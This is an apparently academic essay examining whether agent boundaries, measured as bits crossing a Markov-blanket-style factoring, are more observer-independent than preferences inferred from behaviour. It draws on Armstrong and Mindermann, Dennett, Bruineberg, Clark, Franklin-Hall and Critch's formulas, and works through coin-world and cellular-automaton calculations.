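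Suppose Ann picks tea every time someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Score for tea | Score for coffee | How Ann chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| She wants coffee and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| She wants nothing and follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the scores |

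Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct all three for any policy. In the first, each action the person takes scores 1, every other action scores 0, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate score. In the second, the sign of every score is reversed and she takes the action with the lowest. In the third, every score is zero and the planner produces the same policy regardless of the scores. Such a planner also works with any other reward function. Even if Ann wanted pineapple juice more than anything else, a planner that picks tea regardless would fit her behaviour perfectly. Behaviour alone therefore places no limit on what she wants.

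This matters to anyone who tries to help her. The regret of a policy π is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible result:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R),

where V\*(R) is the highest total score that any policy could expect under R, and V(π, R) is what π can expect. Suppose a helper has to bring Ann one drink. If he brings tea, but she scores tea at −1 and coffee at 1, the regret is 2, which is the largest possible. If he decides by flipping a coin, the expected regret is 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which implies that he can't guarantee anything better. Whatever an ignorant helper does, some reward function makes his regret at least half of the maximum.

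### Why simplicity does not help

Most people would reject the perverse Ann at once because the explanation seems needlessly complicated. When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They argue that the principle fails here for two reasons.

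First, the opposite of any explanation is about as simple as the explanation itself. Define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If (p, R) fits Ann's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), and a program needs only a few extra characters to turn one into the other. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Ann wants tea or wants to avoid it.

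Second, the three explanations in the table are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three adds only a few lines to the policy, such as an instruction to take the highest score.

The true explanation of a person's choices is probably longer than the simplest one. Suppose that Ann picks tea from Monday to Thursday but coffee on Friday, when the barista recommends it. A friend might say that she always wants tea but gives in to the barista. It is simpler to say that she wants exactly what she picks, because the friend's explanation has to account for all her choices and also identify which are mistakes. A helper would bring Ann tea on Friday if he accepted the friend's explanation and coffee if he accepted the simpler one.

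Describing real mistakes takes much more detail than this. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a person's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of someone's choices would have to include how strong this effect is for that person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

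The argument has some gaps. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation of Ann is a single character. The results therefore apply only to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex, and they support this with examples rather than a proof. But the result about opposite explanations doesn't rely on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't find out what Ann wants by choosing the simplest explanation.

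People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. For example, most of us assume that a man who burns his dinner didn't want it burnt, even though he did everything necessary to burn it.

Critch's contrast is less sharp when observers share assumptions. Two people who watch Ann will both conclude that she likes tea, so in that sense her preference is intersubjectively observable. But they agree partly because of what they have in common, and people sometimes disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles,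 and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. An AI system that shares none of these human assumptions would have even less reason to agree.

Ann may still have a preference that the observer can't discover, just as a coin in a locked box has landed heads or tails even if nobody ever sees it. But Armstrong and Mindermann also compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. If the missing assumptions are value judgements, an observer who uses them to say what Ann wants is doing more than reporting a fact about her.

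### Agents who never make mistakes

If Ann always chose perfectly, the problem would be smaller, but Armstrong and Mindermann report that Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished two kinds of ambiguity that would remain. One is the choice of zero point and unit, which is as harmless for reward functions as for utility functions. The other is that different rankings can lead to the same behaviour in the environments where the observer has watched the agent.

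Suppose Ann walks through a park to a café every morning. She may want to reach the café, or she may enjoy the park and stop at the café because it is there. If the city closes the park and she takes the street to the café, the park can't have been her only reason. If she accepts a ten-minute detour but stays at home when it takes fifteen, the café is worth between ten and fifteen extra minutes of walking to her. Each change in her surroundings rules out some reward functions that fitted her earlier behaviour.

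According to Armstrong and Mindermann's summary, Amin and Singh showed that an observer can remove this second ambiguity by watching optimal behaviour across a class of environments that includes every possible way actions could lead to outcomes. No one can watch a person in all of these, so for people the result describes an ideal. It still gives an experimenter a next step, which is to change something on which the remaining explanations differ.

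The method works only if the observer can assume that Ann chooses well. Without this assumption, he can still explain her walk along the street by saying that she hates the café and has again picked the worst option. Watching her in a new environment shows him more of her policy, but he can explain all of it in the same way, by reversing her preferences and saying that she chooses badly.

### Asking people what they want

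An observer can also ask Ann what she prefers. Dietrich and List point out that in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi already treated both people's choices and their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction as indicators of what they value. These expressions can correct what an observer infers from the choices. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, describes Janet, who takes a job at a company called Soulcrushingjobs.com because she sees no other way to feed her children. Edelman thinks Janet prefers, if anything, a better situation, even though her choice seems to show that she prefers this job.

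Edelman proposes a structured interview that asks people what they pay attention to when they choose, then tests whether they pay attention to it only as a means to something else. For instance, the interviewer might ask whether they would gladly let a clone take over the task if the results were the same. A driver who watches the road to avoid a crash would probably say yes. Someone who is honest with friends because honesty is part of a good friendship would probably want to keep doing it herself. Edelman reports that the different tests almost always agree, but this is his own impression, not a measurement of whether separate interviewers reach the same result.

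He also concedes, in Critch's favour, that people's answers about their values are much harder to verify than purchases and votes, which leave records anyone can check. Those answers also depend on how well people can examine and describe their own minds.

Testimony alone can't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's argument either, because speaking is another kind of behaviour. If Ann wants coffee but perversely picks tea, she may just as perversely say she wants tea. To learn from her words, an observer has to assume that people mostly say what they want. Almost everyone would accept this assumption, but Ann's words and actions can't establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

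In such cases, there may have been no preference to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several reasons why someone's preferences may be incomplete. Sometimes a person already has a ranking and would find it if she thought about it. Sometimes she could settle on either ranking, and which one is undetermined. Asking her can reveal a preference in the first case but may create one in the second. The reader who replied to Critch could accept this, since a person's not having ranked two options is also a fact about her. But observers who disagree about what she prefers may then both be wrong.

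Preferences also change. Critch describes them as sloshing around between people, who tend to adopt the preferences of those near them, and he considers this useful for cooperation. A preference that lasts only a week is still a fact during that week, just as today's temperature is a fact even if tomorrow's is different. But an observer has less time to gather evidence about it.

### Looking inside the agent

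Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only what an agent does, but someone who can inspect the agent's internals knows more. Suppose three programs all order tea every time. The first stores a score of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and orders the drink with the higher score. The second stores −1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and orders the drink with the lower score. The third stores no scores and always orders tea. These programs implement the three explanations of Ann. Someone who sees only the orders could never tell the programs apart, but anyone who reads the code can do so in a minute, and different readers will agree.

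However, the code doesn't settle what the second program wants. Its numbers could be scores, in which case it wants coffee and chooses perversely, or penalties, in which case it wants tea and chooses well. Readers who agree on every line of the code could still disagree about which they are. To decide, they need a rule that connects the mechanism to a preference, such as "a system wants whatever its scores steer it towards". Under this rule, the first two programs both want tea. The rule is reasonable, but it comes from the readers and not from the code.

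Evidence about people's brains raises the same difficulty. Dietrich and List accept that such evidence can bear on what someone prefers, but they reject replacing preferences with brain processes in explanations of behaviour. They argue that the mind is a higher-level notion than the brain, and that the study of choice cannot be reduced to the study of neurons. A brain scan would then be evidence of a preference in roughly the way that a fossil is evidence of how an animal lived. It can be very good evidence, but only for someone with a theory that links the scan to the preference.

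An artificial neural network is an intermediate case. Its developers can read every number in it, which nobody can do with a brain. But the numbers come from training, and no programmer wrote a line that ranks one outcome above another. Someone with complete access to the code may therefore still not know what the system prefers. Preferences are clear from source code only if someone wrote them there in a readable form, as with the travel program.

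### Mutual information is also an inference

Critch contrasted preferences, which observers have to infer, with bits, which they can count. But observers can't see mutual information directly either, because it is a property of probabilities and they see only what happens. The formulas in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* use the probabilities of the world's possible histories, and only one of those histories takes place. An observer has to estimate infiltration from how the viscera, the boundary and the environment behave over time, much as he infers Ann's taste from how she behaves in cafés.

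Such estimates can be wrong. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin four times, and both get heads, heads, tails, tails. Someone who calculates the mutual information from these frequencies will get 1 bit, although the coins are independent and the true value is 0. Two fair coins match on all four flips one time in sixteen on average. A longer record reduces such errors, but working out how long it has to be is a difficult statistical problem.

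The best remaining argument for Critch is that the two inferences respond differently to more data. As the two people keep flipping, the coins will stop matching and every observer's estimate will approach 0 bits, whatever that observer believed at the start. But even after watching Ann drink ten thousand more cups of tea, observers can't determine whether she likes tea or perversely avoids coffee unless they also agree on how her preferences lead to her choices.

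## The case that both depend on the observer

Both observers in the two-coin example knew which variables to compare, but in a forest or a computer network, somebody first has to decide what the variables are. Critch's formulas give a number of bits only after an observer has split the world into V, A, P and E. Similarly, an observer can infer Ann's preferences from her choices only by assuming something about how she chooses. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that an agent exists only relative to a way of modelling the world. If they are right, its boundary and preferences also exist only relative to that model, and Critch needs another reason to favour boundaries over preferences.

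### Agents as a way of predicting things

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a method of prediction that he called the intentional stance. You assume that an object is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. For example, you could say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C, believes that the room is too cold, and will therefore turn on the heating. Talk of wants adds little here, since you could also predict this from the thermostat's design or from the way a metal strip inside it bends as it cools. But it helps a great deal with a chess program, because nobody could work out the program's next move from the voltages in its chips, while a good player can often guess it by assuming that the program wants to win.

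Since the person who predicts decides whether to take this stance, two people may treat different things as agents. John Wentworth accepts this in *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* He sometimes models other people as planning to reach a goal and sometimes as following a script, and someone else might model the same people differently. But he thinks that if agency is subjective, it's surprising that nearly everyone counts humans as agents and rocks as not. He compares this to the evolution of crabs. Crab-like bodies have evolved several times from different ancestors, so a biologist who knows this expects deep differences between crabs and is instead surprised that their shapes are so similar.

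Wentworth finds the same puzzle in probability. If probabilities are only degrees of belief, nothing stops someone from concluding each evening that the sun is less likely to rise tomorrow because it has already risen so often. Yet hardly anyone reasons like this. He thinks that in such cases the world usually contains some structure that people recognise because doing so helps with many different goals. He leaves open what that structure is in the case of agents.

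A boundary could plausibly be useful to observers with different goals. If the forest affects a deer almost entirely through its senses, anyone who knows the deer's state and what it can see, hear and smell can predict its next move without tracking the rest of the forest. This helps a hunter, a vet and a photographer, although they want different things from the deer.

One reader of the post doubted that "subjective" was the right word. People once disagreed about whether heat was a gas, a liquid or a kind of motion, but their disagreement didn't make heat subjective. The reader thought agents are no more subjective than heat or oranges, and that people disagree about them because "agency" mixes several properties that nobody has yet separated.

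Wentworth also warns that people may agree less than they seem to. He suspects that they mean very different things by "consciousness", and perhaps by "human values". Critch could use this to defend a weaker claim, that boundaries and preferences both depend on the observer but observers agree more about boundaries. However, people who disagree about what "human values" means could still agree that Ann prefers tea.

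### Four conditions and a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more systematic argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from an existing definition under which a system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and pursues that goal by adapting its actions to what it perceives. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

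| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary | What counts as inside | Someone holding a stick may or may not include the stick |
| Being the source of its actions | Which variables the causal model contains | A bird flaps its wings, but a wrecking ball makes a wall fall |
| A goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20°C fits the goal of setting 20°C |
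| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

The example of the stick comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. Abel and colleagues give a modern example, a learning program that uses a neural network to process what it observes. An engineer could treat the whole network and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers, with the earlier layers counted as part of its surroundings. This choice can change important quantities, including the agent's optimal policy.

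Abel and colleagues argue that boundaries and preferences both depend on an assumption from outside the system. For preferences, they rely partly on the result that a reward function of zero fits any behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann also use. For boundaries, they rely on the many plausible places to draw one.

But a fact can be relative to a frame without being subjective. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moves at 100 km/h relative to the ground, and neither statement depends on anyone's opinion. Likewise, the person and the person with her stick are two systems, each with its own infiltration. Two observers who draw the line in different places may only be describing different systems. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries might differ from the other conditions in this way, since a new boundary picks out a new agent, but they reply that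 their argument would still stand on the other three conditions.

Their stronger claim is that the choice of frame is arbitrary, but they don't prove it. They call their argument purely philosophical, don't formally define a reference frame, and say it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. One candidate they mention, based on Dennett, is to choose the frame that predicts or explains the most. If such a principle ruled out nearly all frames, observers would still have to choose one, but they would mostly make the same choice.

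### Two frames with nothing beneath them

Garrabrant, who had questioned Critch's clean split between the active and passive parts of a boundary, prefers his own more general tool, the Cartesian frame. A frame consists of the agent's options, the environment's possible states, and a rule that determines which world results from each pair of option and state. Every boundary can be rewritten as a frame, but not every frame comes from a boundary. One of Garrabrant's reasons for preferring frames is that we may want to use several at once even though they don't all come from a single factoring of the world.

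Suppose a room has two lamps, each on or off, so the room has four possible states. Ann controls the left lamp and can't see the right one. In the natural frame, she chooses whether the left lamp is on, and the environment determines whether the right lamp is on. If she can instead see the right lamp before she chooses, she can decide whether the two lamps match. In a frame that fits this situation, her options are "match" and "differ", and the environment still determines whether the right lamp is on.

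Each frame covers all four states without gaps or double counting, but no finer factoring contains both. Such a factoring would need three independent yes/no parts (the left lamp, the right lamp and whether they match). Those would have eight combinations, and the room has only four states. So someone who uses both frames can't treat them as two ways of grouping the same basic parts.

A reader replied to Garrabrant that a theory of boundaries could allow two equally valid boundaries in the same world. Critch defines boundaries in terms of information, not physical surfaces, so an observer can choose what the variables represent. The reader also thought that frames provide a general language for reasoning about agents, while a boundary is a condition that a system must meet to contain an agent. A theory of agents shouldn't identify any in a gas at equilibrium, but a general language should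 still be able to describe the gas.

On this reply, boundaries remain checkable, since two observers can each draw one and then count the bits that cross each boundary, but an agent no longer has just one. That matters for Critch's practical aims, because an instruction to respect Ann's boundary is incomplete if she has several and it doesn't specify which.

### Is a blanket part of the world or of a model?

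The longest dispute about whether boundaries depend on the observer concerns Markov blankets in Friston's theory of living systems. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, separate two uses of the term. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a statistical model, and scientists use it to work out which variables they can ignore. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They argue that many writers switch between the two without noticing, and so mistake a feature of the model for a real boundary.

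One of their examples is a computer simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles move in a "primordial soup". After the soup settled, Friston recorded which particles affected each other electrochemically. He defined the eight most densely connected as internal states, then traced their blanket, which consists of their direct causes, their direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. On the screen, the blanket surrounds the internal particles like a cell membrane.

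Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston did not justify counting only the electrochemical interactions, when the particles also affect each other through ordinary mechanical forces. He also assumed in advance how many particles would form the inside. The ring is unsurprising too, because most of the interactions are short-range, so the particles that affect the internal ones are bound to be near them. More generally, in any network of causes, someone has to label a variable as internal before its blanket can be identified, and labeling a different variable as internal gives a different blanket.

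Their example of a knee-jerk reflex shows how far a blanket can be from the edge of a body. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, nerve cells in the spine fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can also make these cells fire. Suppose a scientist treats the command as the inside. The nerve cells are its direct effect, so they belong to the blanket. So does every other direct cause of their firing, including the hammer in the doctor's hand. These causes belong because, if you know that the cells fired, learning that the hammer didn't strike makes it more likely that the brain sent a command.

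Treating the spinal cells as the inside doesn't help, because the blanket then contains the kick and anything else that could directly move the leg, such as another person's foot. A more detailed model would remove the hammer from the blanket, since the hammer acts on a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. But then what the blanket contains depends on how detailed the model is. There is no obvious place to stop adding detail, since one can always find a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the last synapse.

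Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses Markov blankets to find the real edges of agents faces a dilemma. If a blanket is only a feature of a model, it is unobjectionable, but it doesn't show where an agent ends. If it is a real boundary, the theory needs further premises about which variables and level of detail to use. Where the boundary falls then depends on those premises, and the success of the mathematics elsewhere doesn't support them.

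Critch escapes part of this, because his factoring divides the world itself and he can put the hammer in E. But he also takes on the second half of the dilemma, since he needs a reason to prefer a factoring that puts the hammer outside the patient to one that doesn't. (Whether the choice of factoring also changes the number of bits is a technical matter that examples can settle.)

### Replies to the dilemma

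The journal published 35 commentaries with the article, which disagree about how serious its criticism is. Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, want the criticism to go further because they think neither kind of blanket can determine where a mind ends. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real things. Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, defends real blankets, but accepts that their reality depends on how physics separates any system from its environment and that this requires a metaphysical foundation.

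The best reply to Bruineberg and colleagues rejects the standard they use to judge blankets. According to one commentary, we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary. A theory's reliance on extra assumptions also doesn't make those assumptions arbitrary or make the boundary a mere tool. Measurement supports this point, since it also relies on assumptions. A mercury thermometer shows the temperature only if mercury expands evenly as it warms, but nobody infers that temperature is just a feature of our model of mercury. We can test the assumption with other kinds of thermometer. The reply therefore succeeds for boundaries only if observers can test a factoring in a comparable way, for instance by finding that very different methods lead to the same one.

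### Many boundaries that keep changing

In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark accepts that organisms have Markov blankets but denies that any one of them is special. He was answering the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who had used them to place the edge of the mind where signals enter through the senses and leave mainly through the spinal cord. Clark argues that a living thing consists of blankets within blankets. A liver cell has one, and the whole liver has another. If someone relies on a notebook to remember addresses, as a spider relies on its web to catch food, the notebook is outside her body but may be part of a larger system that includes them both.

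Which of these boundaries we stress depends on what we want to explain. In one of Clark's examples, a surgeon replaces the lens of someone's eye with an artificial one that can also detect infrared light. Perhaps only a surgeon would care about the boundary between the new lens and the nerves behind it. Everyone else would say the person now sees infrared.

Boundaries also change during a life. A blind person's cane extends what she can sense while she holds it, and becomes one more object to look for when she loses it. Clark's most extreme case is a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly. The two have different shapes, eat different food and move in different ways, so no stable arrangement of blankets lasts from one stage to the other. Yet the animal hasn't died. Clark therefore identifies the agent with a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries. (Agents that merely move raise a separate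 mathematical problem.)

Clark makes a strong case against a unique and permanent boundary, but a weaker one against objective boundaries. Our interests determine whether we study the liver or one of its cells, but they don't create the cell's membrane. One observer can ask about the whole liver and another about the cell, and both can be right and check each other's answers. The notebook is a harder case because whether it belongs to a person's mind seems to depend on what we decide to call a mind. Clark himself says that restating such questions in terms of Markov blankets doesn't help answer them.

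### Boundaries that depend on knowledge or on law

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple's interviewer, a researcher who writes as Chipmonk, proposes another kind of relativity, in which other agents are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. If you had a detailed brain scan of Ann and could simulate it, she would stop being sovereign from your perspective, and the idea of a boundary would no longer apply.

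This makes Ann's sovereignty relative to a particular party, but not to anyone's opinion. A third person could check whether the owner of the scan can predict what she will do. However, Critch's formulas handle the case badly. While the scanner is running, exfiltration is high, because information leaves Ann's brain without passing through anything she says or does. Suppose a perfect simulation then stays synchronized with her. The simulation is part of the environment, so an observer who knows the environment already knows Ann's viscera, and observing them directly adds no bits. Exfiltration therefore falls to zero when Ann has the least privacy.

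A commenter named Miyazono pointed out that people have to choose some boundaries by preference, such as property rights and the sovereignty of towns, which depend on culture, custom and local law and vary widely from place to place. Miyazono saw an advantage in admitting this, because designers could then have an AI system respect boundaries the law already protects, without first deriving them from a theory. Even questions about the body may call for preferences, such as when a fetus gets a boundary of its own, or how much of a toxin you can give someone before you violate theirs. The carbon dioxide in your breath is acceptable, and a little alcohol might be.

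In these cases the preferences come first and the boundary follows from them, the reverse of the order Critch had in mind. Such a boundary can still be easy to observe. The line between two gardens depends on people's attitudes, as the value of a twenty-dollar bill does, but any surveyor can find it using the land register. Counting the bits that cross the line would probably reveal nothing about where it is, since worms, rain and conversation cross it freely.

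### Categories that suit many observers

Franklin-Hall's *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* develops a middle view between a world that comes already divided and one that each observer divides at will. It concerns natural kinds, which are groupings that seem to reflect real divisions in nature, such as species or particles. "Animals born on a Tuesday" is a grouping but not a natural kind. Many philosophers hold that the difference between the two is independent of us. Franklin-Hall asks how we could then know which kinds are natural. Scientists choose categories partly to suit what they want to explain, so it would be remarkable luck if those categories matched divisions entirely independent of us.

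She therefore lets natural kinds depend on possible inquirers as well as actual ones. A kind is natural if its category serves us well and would also serve most "neighbouring agents", whose aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. Such a category is a bottleneck, in the sense that many different purposes lead to it.

Franklin-Hall gives two reasons why the world contains such bottlenecks. First, features tend to cluster, so someone who studies birds' feathers and someone who studies their eggs will sort most birds into the same species. Second, some things play a part in many different processes. Neurons help to explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so researchers with different interests will need the category of neuron.

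The agreement has limits, because scientists who cared only about patterns of tooth wear might group some animals with members of another species that live in the same place rather than with their own. Franklin-Hall also concedes that we decide how different from us an agent can be and still count as a neighbour, so natural kinds are only partly objective on her account. She writes mainly about kinds, but notes that the same issues arise for individuals, such as whether there is a fact about what counts as one thing.

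Franklin-Hall's view offers an answer to Wentworth's puzzle when applied to boundaries. The hunter, the vet and the photographer are neighbouring agents, and they all have a use for the line between the deer and the forest. This is close to what Critch means by "inter-subjectively observable", but Critch's observers get the same number of bits when they look at the same variables, while Franklin-Hall explains why they might have picked the same variables to begin with.

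Either kind of agreement can exist without the other. One of Franklin-Hall's examples of an absurd category consists of three ceiling fans and a geranium. Two observers could treat these four objects as viscera, agree on the rest of the factoring and calculate the same infiltration. Their result would be intersubjectively observable, but hardly anyone would have a use for the boundary. Conversely, many observers may find it useful to separate two social groups even if none can count the bits that pass between the groups.

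Preferences can be bottlenecks too. Ann's friends, the owner of her café and a company that sells tea all have reasons to say she prefers tea. The middle view therefore supports Critch's contrast only if boundaries suit a wider range of observers than preferences do. This seems likely for bodies. Someone who only wants to get past Ann in a corridor needs to know where her body ends, but not what she likes to drink. It is less likely for the separation between two social groups, which people may not notice unless they are interested in whom others like and avoid.

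## Whether the count of bits depends on the observer's choices

Critch's contrast relies on a number that different observers can calculate and compare. To calculate it, they must first settle how probable each history of the world is, how to divide the world into V, A, P and E, how long a time step lasts, and how to combine the steps into one number. They must also settle how small that number must be to count as approximately zero. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* specifies only some of these.

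| Choice | What Critch fixes | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| History distribution | A transition function and probabilities for the starting state together give every history a probability | Which starting probabilities to use, and when the history starts |
| Factoring | Each world state matches exactly one combination of V, A, P and E | Which of the many such divisions to use |
| Time step | Time is a single line of discrete steps | How long a step lasts |
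| Aggregation | One number summarises all the steps | Whether it is an average, a discounted average or the maximum |
| Threshold | Zero bits in both directions means a perfect boundary | How many bits still count as approximately zero |

Small examples show how much each choice matters. The calculations below are not Critch's, but they use only his formulas.

### The history distribution

In the coin world with a hole, where someone flips a fair coin at each step, infiltration is 0.31 bits at q = 0.5.

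Now suppose someone glues the coin to the table with heads facing up. The wall still has its hole, and the memory still copies the coin through it with probability q. But the environment has only one possible state, so an observer learns nothing when someone tells her how the coin lies:

I((V′,A′); E | V,A,P) ≤ H(E) = 0.

Infiltration is therefore zero for every q, even at q = 1, when the memory takes no input from the sensor. A bent coin gives values in between. At q = 0.5, infiltration is 0.18 bits if the coin lands heads 90% of the time and 0.035 bits if it lands heads 99% of the time.

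Whether the coin is stuck to the table is a fact, so this example alone doesn't show that infiltration is subjective. But the observer chooses which situations to include. Suppose the coin has stayed in place for a year, but a cleaner may pry it loose next month and start flipping it. An observer who considers only the past year will report a perfect boundary, while one who allows for the cleaner will report a leak.

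An AI safety researcher ran into this problem in 2024 while planning an experiment in which a neural network would learn the factoring, so that nobody would have to choose it by hand. One network would translate each world state into features divided among V, A, P and E. A second would translate them back, and training would penalise any lost detail to keep the factoring close to bijective. Training would also adjust the factoring to minimise estimates of infiltration and exfiltration. Another network would then learn the system's decision rule.

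The researcher planned to test this on cellular automata, which are grids where every cell changes by the same fixed rule in response to the cells near it, including Lenia, which produces smooth patterns that resemble swimming microbes. The test would compare a grid containing only random debris with one containing a glider, a pattern that keeps its shape as it moves. The glider was chosen because it could withstand noise. If the method worked, infiltration and exfiltration would be lower for the glider than for the debris.

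The researcher later withdrew the proposal because the result would depend on which histories the experiment included. A robust glider seems to have a boundary because it would survive many things that could happen to it, such as being in the path of a bullet. The formulas can reflect this only if some of the histories contain bullets.

In the simplest version, the grid contains only the glider, which starts at a random place and moves in a random direction. The researcher suspected that many factorings unrelated to the glider's outline would also have low infiltration and exfiltration in this world, and called this "accidental boundary-ness". The glued coin helps explain this, since little information can leak where little is uncertain. An observer who knows the glider's position and direction can predict everything else.

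In a richer version, the glider meets bullets and rival patterns, so fewer factorings should score well by accident. But the researcher could not find a neutral reason to choose this version. It seemed unnatural to give much probability to starting states arranged so precisely that everything decays into noise, though this judgement also felt subjective.

Burgess (2020), in *Information and Causality in Promise Theory*, makes this dependence explicit in the notation by giving probabilities and mutual information a subscript for the observer who assesses them. He notes that probabilities come from a collection of samples, and that there is no predetermined way to build the collection. Someone who can reset a device may compare many runs from the same starting state, while someone watching a single organism has to compare its states at different moments. Burgess adds that the usual formula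 for mutual information assumes a "godlike" observer who sees both ends of a channel at once. Real observers have to wait for signals from each end and may not have access to what happens inside.

### The factoring

Some differences between factorings don't change the count of bits. If one observer records the sensor's states as heads and tails and another records them as 1 and 0, they get the same count, because each state has the same probability under either name. The same is true of any one-to-one relabelling within V, A, P or E.

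An observer can change the count by assigning something to a different part. In the coin world without a hole, infiltration is zero because the sensor, which is P, already holds the reading that the memory will copy next. If the observer counts the sensor as part of the environment instead, P is empty and E contains that reading, so infiltration rises from 0 to 1 bit, although nothing in the world has changed.

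An observer can also make a leak disappear from the count. In the world with a hole, if she treats the environment's coin as part of P, then E is empty and infiltration is zero for every q. The hole is still there, but what comes through it now counts as perception.

The infiltration formula treats V and A as a single block, so moving a feature between them can change only exfiltration. The exfiltration formula treats P and E as a single block, so moving a feature between them can change only infiltration. Moving a boundary feature from A to P cannot raise infiltration or lower exfiltration. So when it is unclear whether the viscera or the environment controls a feature such as skin temperature, an observer's choice between A and P may lower one count while raising the other.

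A factoring can mix the parts, since Critch does not require them to occupy separate regions of space. In the coin world without a hole, suppose an observer describes the environment only by whether its coin matches the memory. The factoring is still bijective, because anyone who knows the memory and whether the coin matches it can work out the coin's state. The sensor will show that state next, and an observer who knows whether the two match can predict it only by also knowing the memory. Exfiltration therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit, although nothing physical has left the memory.

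As with Bohr's stick, the observers in these examples may just be describing different systems. Infiltration is 0 bits with the sensor in the boundary and 1 bit with the sensor in the environment, and both counts are correct. But then the count is objective only once the factoring is specified. According to a footnote in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, it isn't clear how to specify a person's environment in advance, though it should turn out to be roughly everything except the person. Specifying it that way requires already being able to tell the person from everything else, which makes counting bits unnecessary for finding the person.

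### Why low leakage cannot select the factoring

Observers could perhaps use the count to choose the factoring, by agreeing on whichever one leaks the fewest bits. The proposal to train a neural network relied on this idea. However, one factoring leaks no bits in any possible world.

One factoring puts the complete state of the world into V and gives A, P and E only one possible state each. Each world state still matches exactly one combination of the four parts. Infiltration is zero because E never varies, so it can't provide information about anything. Exfiltration is zero because P′ and E′ never vary, so V can't provide information about them. The decision rule can be the world's transition function, which has no description error. These results hold for every history distribution, time step and way of aggregating. No other factoring can do better, because mutual information is never negative.

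Critch defines a living system as a *part* of the world, which seems to exclude this case. But an observer could put everything in V except one speck of dust, which goes in E. If the speck interacts with nothing, both measures are still zero. Critch's requirement that the boundary carry influence in both directions would exclude this division, but someone would still have to decide how much influence is enough.

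An example from cellular automata also passes this test. Suppose each cell in a grid responds only to itself and its immediate neighbours. Let V be any square patch, A the ring of cells around it, P the next ring, and E all the other cells. The next state of V and A depends only on the current V, A and P, so E adds no information about it. The next state of P and E depends only on the current A, P and E, so V adds no information about that. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore exactly zero, whether the patch contains a glider, debris or nothing, and however many bullets are fired at it.

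The same argument works in Lenia with thicker rings, because its cells respond to others further away. A richer world therefore wouldn't rule out every accidental boundary. The researcher had seen a related danger, that the learning method might always rely on nearby cells affecting each other. The researcher suggested scrambling the grid so that the network would have to discover which cells were neighbours. Scrambling would make the patches harder to find but would not remove them.

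Critch's formulas measure what goes *around* the boundary, so they can't distinguish a membrane that blocks most things from a layer of open water that lets them all through. Both can score zero as long as everything that enters appears in the boundary first. To tell a cell from an arbitrary drop of water, an observer also has to measure what the boundary keeps out.

Research on neural networks has a similar problem. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* cites a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that any network can match any algorithm if researchers place no limits on the map between them. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, but the post points out that this limit is also a modelling choice. Someone searching for factorings could consider only simple ones or connected regions of space, but would have to justify that limit by something other than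 the number of bits.

### Time steps, averages and thresholds

In the coin world, an observer who records only every second step finds a full bit of infiltration where there is no hole. The patches have the same weakness. If she records a cellular automaton only at every tenth step, influence can travel ten times as far between records, so the rings have to be ten times as thick.

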